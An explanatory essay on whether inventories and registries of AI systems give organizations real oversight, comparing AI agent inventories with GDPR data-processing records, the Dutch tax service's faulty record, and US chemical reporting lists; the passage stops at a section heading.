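# Can inventories and registries of AI systems make oversight possible inside organizations?

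## What is an AI inventory, and what is it meant to make possible?

An AI inventory is a list that an organization keeps of the AI systems it uses, with details such as who is responsible for each one and what data it can reach. A registry is a list that a public authority keeps and that organizations must report to. Regulators, standards bodies and security advisers now press companies and governments to draw up such lists, on the theory that nobody can oversee a system that hasn't been listed. That theory can be tested, because authorities have previously asked organizations to list the ways they process personal data and the chemicals they hold, and have asked banks to list the models they rely on.

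Staff at a hypothetical but ordinary mid-sized insurer use two chat assistants, one that the firm pays for and one that they reach through their own accounts. The firm's claims and recruitment software both have AI features, which the vendors switched on in an update. The data team has trained a purchased language model further on old claims letters three times, and two of those versions are still running. In finance and marketing, people with no programming background have built small agents that read mail, fill in spreadsheets and send reminders. When the chief executive asks how many AI systems the firm runs, the head of IT and the data team give different numbers, and neither number includes the recruitment software.

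*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company had approved 300 AI agents, but in August 2026 it switched on a tool that searches for them and found 18,000 active on its computers. The figure comes from a keynote by the president of CrowdStrike, which sells the tool. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without permission. The count included coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it may contain many copies of a few products that managers broadly knew about. Still, a list of the 300 approved agents would have been a poor guide to what was running.

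Much of the confusion in such cases comes from the word "system", which covers several kinds of thing. A *model* is the trained AI program itself, such as a large language model, apart from any particular use of it. A *fine-tune* is an existing model that has been trained further on new data; the insurer has three. An *AI agent* is a model set up to carry out tasks over many steps, with access to tools, data or accounts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are harder to govern than ordinary software because the breaches organizations fear, such as data leaks, arise from sequences of actions rather than single ones. A *use case* is one purpose for which an organization uses AI, and it is the unit that US federal agencies count.

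These units can give different counts. Suppose the insurer's staff have built forty agents that all call the same purchased model. A list of models has one entry, a list of agents has forty, and both may be correct. Nobody can judge whether the insurer's list is complete until the insurer decides what gets its own entry.

### What an entry holds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI system inventory, in the playbook to its AI Risk Management Framework, as "an organized database of artifacts relating to an AI system or model". These artifacts include documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of the people in charge. Each item in the inventory, with the facts recorded about it, is an *entry*.

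Lists for particular settings are more specific. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes that small and medium-sized firms record at least each agent's business owner, technical owner, purpose, risk class, data class, and permissions. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), has federal agencies state the problem the AI should solve, its stage of development, its vendor, the data used for any training or fine-tuning, and whether personal information is involved. It also calls for entries for AI embedded in other software, which would include the insurer's recruitment system.

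Most versions share a common core. For an agent that the insurer uses to sort incoming claims, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims; a named engineer | Know whom to question, and who must fix a fault |
| Purpose | Sorts claims and drafts refusals, which staff approve | Compare the stated use with the real one |
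| Data | Claim files, including medical reports | Work out which privacy rules apply |
| Access | Reads the claims database; cannot send mail | Judge how much damage an error could do |
| Risk class | High | Decide how much review the agent needs |
| Status | Live since March; last review in June | Find agents that have outlived their use |

Firms often cannot fill in the owner field of an AI inventory. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, most of whose organizations had AI agents active in core systems. Responsibility for how those agents log in and what they can access was spread across different teams.

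### The case for keeping a list

The simplest argument for an inventory is that it lets an organization quickly answer questions that would otherwise take days of phone calls. NIST gives a narrow example, when a model was last refreshed, and a broad one, how many models the organization is using. If a vendor announces a security flaw in a model, the insurer needs to know which of its fine-tunes came from that model and which departments use them. Staff can look this up if the inventory has good entries. Otherwise they have to ask around, and the people they most need to reach may not know that their software contains the model.

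For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and domain experts in AI governance at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives. Nearly all the interviewees said that explaining what agents do first requires an inventory that shows which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One of them said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

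An agent usually runs with the permissions of the person who built it. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, described how a colleague with clearance to see patients' health information could build an agent and share it with someone without clearance, who could then use it to see the records. The database's access controls would not detect the problem. Practitioners therefore wanted an "agent card" alongside the inventory, listing the tools and other agents that an agent connects to, how far it can act alone, and evidence that it has no more access than its task needs. They also asked for maps of which agents depend on which others, so that someone could see what else would fail if one of them did.

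Ten interviews are weak evidence of a consensus, and Elsayed and Jones work at Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. They also thank Credo AI's experts for perspectives that informed the findings. The survey figures they give are about automatic blocks on agents that break policy, which 80.2% of the executives rated critical or highly critical, and audit trails, at 76.1%, so they are not direct evidence about inventories. The interviews do show how people who deal with the problem reason about it, and others with different employers reason the same way. Andrew Obadiaru, a former auditor who is now head of security at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that the first step is "to know what you have", and the next is to match each agent to the permissions it actually has. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says that governance in every jurisdiction begins "with an inventory, an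 owner, a credential policy, and an audit trail".

*The Integrator Advantage* also makes the commercial case. It argues that a firm needs governance before it can move agents beyond the pilot stage, because managers will not give real authority to software they cannot account for.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed in draft guidelines that financial institutions keep an "accurate and up-to-date" inventory of AI use cases, systems or models, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore*. The draft made boards and senior managers responsible for the inventory, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The authority issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that they cover every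 financial institution and all forms of AI, and take effect a year later.

### The case against relying on one

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that lists produce control. Writing down that an agent can read medical reports does not stop it from reading them. Keeping the list also takes effort, which goes into filling out the form. Departments learn which answers bring the fewest follow-up questions, the compliance office counts entries, and the board mistakes a rising total for progress. The people who know most about an unapproved agent are those who built it, and they have the least reason to report it. The organization may end up worse off than with no list, because its managers have stopped worrying.

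*Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a poll of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organizations, and 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about. Since these percentages add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been in both groups. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so old ones can keep their passwords and permissions long after anyone needs them. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, the Alliance's commentary on the same survey, suggests that firms may see enough for daily operations but not enough for assurance.

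The survey is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. A firm could also have found stray agents in the spring and reasonably feel confident in the winter, because finding them may have improved its view of what it runs. Still, the finding is consistent with the sceptic's fear that firms can be more confident than their knowledge justifies.

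*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a rival approach, in which independent parties attest that the preconditions for any consequential action, such as a payment, hold before it is taken. This check works even on an agent that nobody listed, as long as the agent has to pass through the checkpoint. But somebody still has to decide which actions need a checkpoint and know which routes bypass it, and it helps to know what agents exist and what they can reach. The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed asked for live monitoring and a "kill switch" as well as inventories, and none of the advocates above claims that a list is enough.

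A lot therefore depends on how the list connects to the rest of the organization. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI in large firms, contrasts an inventory that depends on surveys and ad hoc reports with one that staff maintain as part of admitting and releasing systems. An agent that nobody reports can still run under the first arrangement, but under the second, an agent needs an entry before it can go live, at least on the platforms the firm controls.

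### From a list to oversight

Five steps have to succeed before an inventory gives the insurer any real control over its claims agent. First, somebody has to list the agent. Second, the entry has to describe it accurately. Suppose the claims department wrote that staff approve every refusal, but since the summer staff have been approving refusals in batches of fifty without reading them. The entry is no longer true. Third, somebody has to put the agent in the right risk class. They usually work from the description, so the false statement about approval may put the agent in too low a class. Fourth, a person with the authority to demand changes has to read the entry. Fifth, that person has to act by cutting the agent's access, ordering a test, or switching it off.

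The US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies' chief AI officers to maintain their agency's AI inventory and track high-impact uses centrally. Agencies must discontinue any high-impact use that falls short of minimum controls.

Losses along the way multiply. Imagine that an organization has 100 risky AI systems. It lists 70% of them, which leaves 70. It puts 80% of those in the right risk class, which leaves 56. Someone with authority reviews 50% of those, which leaves 28:

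0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.28

Each rate is good or at least ordinary, yet 72 of the 100 risky systems get no review. The figures are made up. The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each percentage is a share of the systems left after the previous step. It does assume that an unlisted or misclassified system gets no review by some other route, such as a customer's complaint.

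Managers inside the organization would instead report that they had reviewed half of the risky systems, because their records show 56 such systems (leaving aside harmless ones marked risky by mistake) and 28 reviews. That figure omits the 30 unlisted systems and the 14 in the wrong class.

In the same example, listing every system would raise the number of reviews from 28 to 40 if the other rates stayed the same. Reviewing every system classed as high-risk would raise it to 56, even with the original incomplete list. An organization like this one would therefore gain more from adding reviewers than from completing its list. A better list would help the company with 18,000 agents more. If all of its agents belonged on the list and only the approved 300 were there, even perfect classification and review would cover at most 1.7% of them.

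Reviewed systems don't always get the changes they need. If all 28 need a change but only three quarters of them get one, the total falls to 21. Missing systems are also probably riskier than average, since an agent that somebody built without permission has probably had no security check. If each of the 30 unlisted systems carries twice the risk of a listed one, review covers 28 of 130 parts of risk, or about 22%.

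### Three tests

The chain yields three tests for any inventory or registry, whether of AI or of anything else.

*Completeness* is the share of items belonging on a list that appear on it. Measuring it requires a second count from another source, because the list doesn't show what is missing. At the Fortune 500 company, the discovery tool provided that count by searching the machines directly. A registry's missing entries include those of non-filers, the organizations that are required to report but don't.

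*Accuracy* is the share of entries whose recorded facts are true and current. To measure it, someone has to compare the entries with the systems they describe. Many inventories consist largely of self-reports, which come from the party under oversight and which nobody else has checked. Even honest entries go out of date, as the insurer's did. In another survey, which the vendor Strata paid for, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organizations kept a real-time inventory of agents, and 32% relied on records that lagged behind.

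*Usefulness for enforcement* is how far entries lead an overseer to inspect, correct, penalize or stop something. The overseer may be a firm's own risk committee or a government inspector. This test is the hardest to apply, because an inspector who shuts a system down may have learned of it from a complaint and opened the list only afterwards. Evidence that people consult a list does not show that the list changed what they did.

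NIST similarly advises organizations to review their model documentation for completeness, usability and efficacy. It also warns that a partial inventory may lack the value of a full one, and suggests that organizations that cannot list everything should at least list their high-risk systems. But somebody has to find a system before anyone can tell whether it is high-risk.

Improving an inventory on one test can make it worse on another. A reviewer who spent fifteen minutes on each of 18,000 agents would need 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and by the end many of the first entries would be out of date. OMB dealt with the same difficulty by letting agencies report twenty common office uses collectively, such as drafting documents and summarizing long reports, unless a particular use is high-impact. This keeps the federal lists short enough to read but hides how often each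 of those uses occurs.

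## What have data-processing records shown about keeping lists inside organizations?

Under a 1995 European data protection directive, organizations reported their uses of personal data to a public authority, which kept a registry. Since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, they have had to keep their own inventories, which the authority sees only if it asks. The law defines "processing" as almost anything an organization does with information about identifiable people, from collecting an address to deleting it, so an insurer must list its payroll as well as its claims files. Europe therefore has eight years' experience with compulsory inventories in ordinary firms and offices, though few people have measured how well they work.

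### From a registry to an inventory

The 1995 Data Protection Directive required an organization to notify its national authority before processing personal data by computer. The organization had to state who it was, why it wanted the data, whose data it would hold, who would receive the data and whether any would leave the EU. The authority put these notices into a register that anyone could inspect.

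The legislators who wrote the GDPR dropped this general duty to notify. In recital 89, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the law's articles, they explained that notification created administrative and financial burdens but did not always improve the protection of personal data. They wanted to concentrate on processing likely to put people at high risk. Thomas Helbing's *Records of Processing Activities (Article 30 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, goes further in its paraphrase, calling notification bureaucratic and of little benefit. The legislators gave no figures. Their judgment is some evidence, since it followed two decades of registries, but it doesn't show how complete the registers were or how often an entry led to an inspection.

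Article 30 of the GDPR replaced notification with the record of processing activities. Each organization is responsible for maintaining its own record and has no duty to submit or publish it. An authority with a registry could at least scan it for anything unusual, but without one it has to choose an organization before it can see any entries.

### What Article 30 asks for

An organization that decides why and how to use personal data is a *controller*, and one that handles data on a controller's behalf, such as a payroll bureau, is a *processor*. Each must keep a record, and a company that plays both parts keeps two. A controller's record has seven items. For the insurer's claims department, they might read like this:

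| Item | Possible entry for claims handling |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | The insurer and its data protection officer |
| Purposes | Assessing and paying claims |
| Categories of people and data | Policyholders and injured third parties; contact details, medical reports |
| Categories of recipients | Repairers, doctors, reinsurers, cloud providers |
| Transfers outside the EU, if any | Cloud provider in the United States, with the safeguards that apply |
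| Deletion dates, where possible | Ten years after the claim closes |
| Security measures, where possible | Encryption; access by job role |

The GDPR doesn't define "processing activity", the unit that each entry in an organization's records covers. Germany's data protection authorities describe it as a "business process at an appropriate level of abstraction". Helbing advises grouping entries by business function rather than by IT system, because one system often serves several purposes.

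The record does not have to state the legal ground for the processing, although Helbing recommends adding it, so an inspector can have a fully compliant record and still not know whether the processing is lawful. The record also does not have to name each recipient. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask who received their data are in principle entitled to the names. An organization that recorded only categories of recipients has to find the names elsewhere.

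None of the seven items covers the software that does the work. If the insurer replaces the clerks who sort claims with an AI agent, its entry can stay the same unless the agent's vendor introduces a new category of recipient. Under one narrow exception in the EU's AI Act, a provider that uses sensitive data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk AI system must explain in the record why other data would not do.

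The GDPR exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a record of their data processing, unless the processing carries a risk to people, is more than occasional, or involves criminal records or sensitive data such as health or religion. German employers have to know their employees' religion to deduct church tax from wages, and on the wording of the law that alone obliges nearly all of them to keep a record, whatever their size. Some legal scholars would limit the duty to the sensitive data, but the German authorities take a stricter view. Many small firms may not know whether they are exempt. In a poll of small and medium-sized firms commissioned by the Dutch economy ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), 77% said they knew what the GDPR involves, but only 34% said they knew it well, and many had not heard of some of its specific duties.

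### Checks of real records

A record may never have been written, may lack entries or fields, or may be years out of date. These faults have different causes, but most published checks don't distinguish between them.

The best-documented check of companies comes from the German state of Lower Saxony. In late June 2018, five weeks after the GDPR took effect, the state's data protection commissioner sent a questionnaire to 20 large and 30 medium-sized companies, among them insurers, retailers and travel businesses. LfD Niedersachsen's *Abschlussbericht zur Querschnittsprüfung in Unternehmen* (2019), the commissioner's final report, describes how staff scored the written answers against about 200 criteria in ten subject areas, including the data-processing record, and marked each area green, yellow or red. All 50 companies replied, but more than 40 sent incomplete documents and had to supply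 the rest later.

Staff found fault with companies' data-processing records more often than with breach reporting or contracts with processors, but less often than with technical security. In some cases they could not tell how the company kept its record up to date. Some records had no recognizable entry for standard processes such as running the website or handling job applications, and some lacked contact details.

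An official reading a company's records can notice that standard processes are missing, because nearly every company has a website and hires people, but cannot tell that an insurer left out an unusual project in its fraud department. The Lower Saxony staff read only what companies sent them, and the commissioner acknowledged that the exercise could not show whether the papers as a whole complied with the law. The companies also looked worse than they might have a year later, because several were still putting the new rules into practice when the questionnaire arrived.

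Local government in the same state had similar gaps. The state audit office, the Landesrechnungshof Niedersachsen, told municipalities to write the missing descriptions and complete the unfinished ones without delay. In a later check, the state data protection commissioner found that counties' results depended on how they defined a processing activity (LfD Niedersachsen, *Zweite überörtliche Datenschutzprüfung bei den Kommunen*, 2023).

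Ireland's Data Protection Commission published guidance in 2023 after a sweep of organizations' records. Most of the organizations it examined had failed to maintain an appropriate record, according to *New DPC guidance records of processing activities*, by Mason Hayes & Curran, a law firm that advises clients on the subject. This second-hand account is good evidence that inadequate records were common in the sweep, but it doesn't show how common they are among Irish organizations in general.

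In July 2018 the Dutch regulator announced that it would ask for the records of thirty large companies, chosen at random from ten sectors ranging from metalworking to healthcare, according to Van Quathem (2018), a lawyer who advises on EU data law. A random sample is well suited to judging the quality of records, but the regulator does not seem to have published its findings, so the study adds no evidence.

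In the 2021 audit round, auditors of the Dutch central government asked each ministry what measures it had in place to keep its data-processing record current, accurate and complete (Rijksoverheid, 2021). This tested whether a procedure existed, so a ministry with a good procedure could pass even if its record was poor. Even so, the next round concluded that keeping records up to date once again needed action (Rijksoverheid, 2023).

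No authority appears to have published the share of organizations in a random sample that keep complete records of their data processing. No such figure seems to exist for France or the United Kingdom, or from academic researchers. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate the entries are, either.

### Seven years at the Dutch tax service

The fullest account of a single data-processing record concerns the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, which holds data on practically everyone in the country. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in a letter to the finance ministry, *Verwerkingsregisters AVG en Wpg van Belastingdienst* (2025), that the record had never met the legal requirements, so the service had been in breach of the GDPR since the law first applied.

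The tax service already had an internal overview of its data processing before 2018, which it updated in 2013 and again in 2018. According to the annex to the regulator's letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bevindingen en conclusies registers van verwerkingsactiviteiten Belastingdienst*, a broad group of staff could add entries in the run-up to the GDPR with too little control over how they did so, and it was unclear who was responsible for maintaining the record afterwards. The entries soon became inconsistent with one another. The junior finance minister told parliament in 2019 that the record was not in order, and in 2023 the government's auditors called it outdated, incomplete and inconsistent. When the regulator looked in 2025, many entries still dated from around 2018.

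Adding or changing an entry had become slow. A director had to approve it, a data coordinator had to register it, and the data protection officer then had to accept it after checking for the director's signature. The software sent no reminder when someone's turn came, and some entries had spent two years in the process. Helbing warns about giving the data protection officer this kind of role, because the law also requires the officer to monitor compliance, and officers who prepare the record end up checking their own work.

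Staff also disagreed about whether entries should describe the tax service's legal tasks or its business processes. The privacy team chose business processes because they matched the lines of responsibility, but it had no clear definition of them that fitted the way the service worked. The regulator thought this had made it very hard to achieve a uniform and complete record.

The service started repair projects in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and all three failed, mainly for lack of staff and central direction. A fourth began at the end of 2024. The privacy team dropped the old approach and asked every directorate to fill in a spreadsheet, working from a separate list of all 835 business processes. The team could check the entries against that list for gaps.

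By 1 July 2025, the new spreadsheet did not cover all of the processing, and 37% of its entries had every field filled in. The other 63% lacked information such as the purpose, the recipients or the retention period. Because some processing was missing from the spreadsheet, less than 37% of all processing had a complete entry. The completed entries may also have been inaccurate, because the privacy team did not have enough staff to check what the directorates sent. Some directorates wrongly believed that they processed no personal data.

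The tax service is a single government department, and an unusually large and old one, so it cannot represent all organizations. But its difficulties have ordinary causes. Nobody was responsible for upkeep, the people who knew the facts had other work, and updating an entry was a nuisance. A company that starts an AI inventory with a one-off survey of its departments can expect the same decay, probably sooner, because staff can build an AI agent in an afternoon, while tax collection changes slowly.

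### From records to enforcement

In its letter, the Dutch regulator describes records as the basis on which it and the data protection officer can supervise the tax service independently. In 2018 it called a correct record an important first indication of whether a company complies. Helbing likewise writes that authorities use the record for an overview and an initial assessment of lawfulness.

There seems to be no published count of how often investigators ask for the data-processing record first, or of how many decisions depended on its contents. Authorities can't use a record they see only on request to decide where to look. In its 2023 check, the Lower Saxony commissioner's office asked local authorities about the population register because the register holds extensive data on every resident, and it based its additional questions on the subjects of recent complaints. The record became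 useful after the office had decided where to look. That may be a good reason for the EU to return to a registry with its planned database of high-risk AI systems.

A bad record has limited legal consequences. An authority can fine an organization up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But in May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a breach of Article 30 does not make the processing itself unlawful, and so does not by itself give anyone a right to have their data erased. A missing entry therefore does not stop the processing the way it would stop an AI system from going live in a firm that requires an entry first.

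The tax service was slow to fix its GDPR record. The minister reported the problem to parliament in 2019, auditors confirmed it in 2023, and the regulator placed the service under a special supervision arrangement in April 2024. In a letter of September 2025, the regulator imposed no fine, praised the current effort, asked for a complete record by the end of 2025, and said it would check again in 2026. A softer approach makes sense with a body that is trying to comply. But all this attention went to the list, and the letter does not mention anyone discovering a harmful use of data by reading the list.

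An organization may also keep a decent record and handle data badly. The Lower Saxony results come closest to testing this. After the companies had a chance to improve their answers, none of the fifty had a red mark for its record in the commissioner's breakdown, but at least 19 still had one for technical and organizational security. Some had also assessed the financial risk to the company, when the law requires them to assess the risk to the people whose data it holds.

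A red mark may have been easier to earn in one subject than in another, so the comparison is rough. It still casts doubt on the idea that a tidy record is a sign of good protection. The record requires only a few general words about security measures, which take little effort to write. No authority seems to have compared later breaches or complaints at organizations with good records and those with bad ones. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether keeping a record makes people's data safer.

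### What the records cost, and who may soon stop keeping them

Estimates of the cost come mostly from parties with a stake in the result. Harta, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory and financial burdens of EU legislation in four Member States*, studied family businesses in Austria, France, Germany and Italy for a foundation that represents such firms. They interviewed companies, chambers of commerce and consultants, and describe Article 30 as requiring continuous work, whereas reporting data breaches takes short bursts. This fits the Dutch experience, in which creating the record was easier than keeping it up to date.

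Helbing considers the extra effort of keeping the record manageable. An organization already needs to know its purposes, recipients and deletion dates to inform people about the use of their data and answer their requests, so it would have to do most of the work even without the record. But this holds only for organizations that comply with those other duties. In one that does not, compiling the record may be the first time anyone asks about these things.

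In May 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 30 as part of Omnibus IV, a package to reduce paperwork. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, went further. The Council's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the text their negotiators agreed in June 2026.

| | Rule still in force | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Text agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
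| Organizations that can be exempt | Fewer than 250 employees | Fewer than 750 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Processing for which they must still keep a record | Any that carries a risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive or criminal data | Any likely to create a high risk | Any likely to create a high risk, and core activities that require a data protection officer |

Core activities of this kind include regularly monitoring people, or processing health data or criminal records, on a large scale. An exempt organization would have to record only those activities. Small German firms must now keep records because they process employment data, but that data alone would no longer trigger the duty. Public bodies get no exemption, so the Dutch tax service still has to finish its record.

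Parliament adopted the package in late November 2026, with between 572 and 627 votes for each of its four bills (První zprávy, *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky*, 2026). The Council still has to adopt it formally (European Parliament Research, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). The new rule takes effect twenty days after publication, and until then the limit of 250 employees applies.

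Supporters argue that growing companies lose their exemptions all at once when they pass a size limit, although they have far fewer staff than a multinational. They can also point out that the present exemption covers almost no employers, since nearly all fall under one of its exceptions. The Commission expects the relief for larger firms to save €380 million a year, but that figure also covers matters such as stock market prospectuses and batteries, so the cost of keeping data-processing records can't be worked out from it.

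The new rule has the same weakness as NIST's advice to list at least the high-risk systems, since a company can't judge the risk of something it hasn't found. Suppose the insurer has 800 employees. Its claims files would stay on the record because handling medical reports on a large scale is part of its core business, but payroll could come off. Somebody would have to notice the AI features in the recruitment software and decide whether they are likely to create a high risk for applicants. The agents that marketing staff built to read customers' mail might never be considered. To keep a full record, the insurer would at least have to ask each department what it does with personal data, even if some departments answer badly.

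However, there is very little evidence that records of routine, low-risk processing protect anyone, and a privacy officer could use the time spent on them to check the security of the claims files. A company would probably do better to review everything quickly and then write careful entries for the risky processing than to describe everything in the same few words. The new text doesn't require an exempt company to do that quick review, although the company's other duties under the GDPR remain.

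Under the agreed text, the Commission is to review the change within five years. The review must cover the reduction in administrative burden, the competitiveness of the companies concerned and, "where appropriate", economic, social and environmental aspects. The text does not specifically require the Commission to find out whether companies that stop keeping full records lose track of what they do with people's data.

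## How complete and accurate are chemical inventories?

Chemical lists are easier to check than data-processing records because auditors have more to compare them with. A large US plant may have to report the same tank of ammonia to several authorities under different laws, and ships' manifests and air monitors provide evidence that doesn't come from the plant's own staff. Government auditors, academics and journalists have used all of these sources and found fewer missing plants than they expected, but a great many wrong numbers.

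### Six lists of chemicals

In December 1984 a cloud of toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious chemical release the next year. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created two of the lists below.

| List | What it lists | Who reports, and to whom |
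|---|---|---|
| Tier II reports | Hazardous chemicals stored on a site, with amounts and locations | Sites above a threshold amount, to state and local emergency planners and the fire department |
| Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) | Yearly releases of about 600 chemicals to air, water and land, and the most held on site at one time | Plants in certain industries with at least ten employees, to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
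| Risk management plans | Worst-case accidents, accident history and precautions for 140 toxic or flammable substances | Sites with more than a threshold amount in one process, to EPA, at least every five years |
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) | Sites holding any of 322 chemicals that terrorists might release, steal or sabotage | The sites, to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
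| Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) inventory | Substances that companies may make or import in the United States | Manufacturers and importers, to EPA |
| REACH registration | Substances on the EU market, each with a dossier of safety data | Companies that make or import a tonne or more a year, to the European Chemicals Agency |

All six work as registries, though several are called inventories. Five still operate. Congress let the legal authority for the sixth, CFATS, lapse in July 2023, and DHS stopped collecting reports and inspecting sites under it.

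### Searching for plants that never filed

Auditors can look for non-filers by checking which plants appear on one list but not another. *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* (2009), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, did this for risk management plans. Its auditors searched the TRI in four states for plants that reported having far more chlorine, ammonia or hydrogen fluoride on site than the amount that requires a plan, and did the same with Oklahoma's Tier II reports. They found 62 such plants with no plan on file. EPA's regional staff could explain 14 of them, leaving 48 suspected non-filers. Three of these were coal-fired power stations that each reported over 100,000 pounds of ammonia, more than ten times the threshold.

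Most of those suspects seem to have done nothing wrong. *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2017) includes EPA's reply, which says that the agency investigated the 39 plants the auditors found through the TRI and that none had needed a plan. The reply gives no result for the 23 from Oklahoma. The regional office responsible for Texas also widened the search to its other states and found more than 250 suspects. Its staff cleared 172 using information they already had and wrote to the other 78, telling each to explain itself or pay a penalty. All but one, an ingredients factory in Arkansas, gave a satisfactory explanation.

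EPA repeated the exercise nationally in 2016 and identified 563 suspected non-filers. When the auditors published their report the following year, the agency had confirmed four of them. Several regional offices were still working through their lists and one had supplied no data, so the total may have risen. But the four offices that had apparently finished had checked a total of 118 plants and found no violations.

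EPA listed the reasons for so many false alarms:

- The TRI asks for the most a site held at one time, whereas the duty to file a plan depends on the amount in a single process. A plant with ammonia in several separate tanks can exceed the threshold in total without exceeding it in any one of them.
- The two programs ignore weak solutions at different strengths. Aqueous ammonia counts toward a plan only at a concentration of 20% or more.
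- Some plants had entered the amount they emitted over the year in the field for the amount they stored.
- A refinery may list a chemical in its plan as part of a "flammable mixture", so a search for the chemical's own name misses it.

The first is the same problem with units that AI inventories have, so an insurer comparing its AI inventory with its software invoices would get similar false alarms.

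These results might mean that nearly every plant that needs a plan has filed one, or that the search was weak. Comparing the two lists can catch a company that reported its ammonia to only one EPA office, but not a company that reported to neither. The TRI also covers only certain industries and leaves out plants with fewer than ten employees. EPA concluded that the comparison was a very inefficient way to find non-filers, and that investigating false alarms took staff away from inspecting plants known to be dangerous.

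DHS had more success with a similar search, described in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2013 DHS compared its CFATS list with EPA's data and wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed to be missing. Of these, 1,571 had already reported, but DHS had missed them because the two databases recorded sites differently and its staff had to match them by hand. Another 361 said they were exempt, and 374 had closed, had too little of any listed chemical, or dropped out for other reasons. The remaining 1,056, nearly a third of those contacted, did have to report.

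The list held about 37,000 sites, so this one comparison showed it had been at least 3% short. Officials believed it covered most of the sites it should, but GAO noted that nobody knew how many were still missing. DHS also asked all 50 states for their lists of chemical sites, but only 14 responded.

Unlisted AI agents are probably riskier than listed ones, but the DHS search didn't show this pattern for chemical sites. DHS classed 24 of the 1,056 late reporters (2.3%) as high-risk and was still assessing another 44. Even if all 44 had proved high-risk, the share would have been 6.4%, compared with about 8% for the whole list. But DHS found these sites because they were already in EPA's data, and sites that avoid every list could be much riskier.

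### Checking the lists against shipping records

Import records can help identify facilities missing from the inventory of risk management plans, because shippers fill them in for customs and have no reason to think about those plans. For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Chemical Import Data May Help EPA Identify Facilities That Need to File* (2014), auditors reviewed manifests for ships that arrived between July 2013 and January 2014. The threshold for a plan is 10,000 pounds of ammonia, and they found four facilities with no plan on file that had received ammonia shipments ranging from 15,000 to more than 56 million pounds each.

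The manifests also showed that two companies without plans had been sent back empty chlorine cylinders. From these, the auditors estimated that the companies had produced or stored between 4,700 and 16,200 pounds of chlorine, above the 2,500-pound threshold. A facility in Arizona was receiving empty ammonia containers, although its plan omitted ammonia. One in Texas had filed a plan for 23 million pounds of ammonia but imported more than 33 million pounds on each of two dates.

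None of this proves a violation. Two of the first four addresses seemed to be corporate offices, so the ammonia may have gone somewhere else, although the auditors found no plan under either company's name. The auditors had not tested the accuracy of the manifests, which they bought from a commercial supplier. A company can also ask customs to keep its name off the public manifest. The auditors could not identify the buyer for 23 ammonia shipments to Louisiana ports, one of them over 87 million pounds.

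Still, the search of shipping records found possible gaps that no comparison of EPA's own lists would have shown. It came out of an unrelated inquiry into a US territory's air programs. The auditors gave EPA the names and suggested that it consider using shipping records routinely. In its later account of its searches for non-filers, EPA mentions the TRI and the DHS list but no shipping records.

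### What "99 percent complete" leaves out

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) calls those data 99 percent complete. Plants must submit their TRI reports by 1 July, and EPA freezes the data in mid-October to write its yearly analysis. The auditors counted as missing only the releases reported after the freeze, which for 2013 to 2016 came to 70.3 million pounds out of 15.2 billion, or just under 0.5%.

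A plant that never reported contributes nothing to either number. The auditors said they did not assess whether plants had met all the reporting requirements or how unreported data affected the analysis. EPA sends reminders to plants that reported the previous year but have not yet reported this year. These reminders seem to work, since about 5% of all reported pounds came in between July and October, but they do not reach plants that have never reported.

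Measuring by weight also makes the list look more complete than measuring by plant. In 2013, 1,192 plants (5.35% of those reporting) filed at least one report after the freeze, but these late reports made up only 0.38% of the pounds. The national total was of little use to someone living next to one of these plants. Measuring by weight also counts a pound of lead the same as a pound of something far less poisonous.

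### Entries for things that have gone

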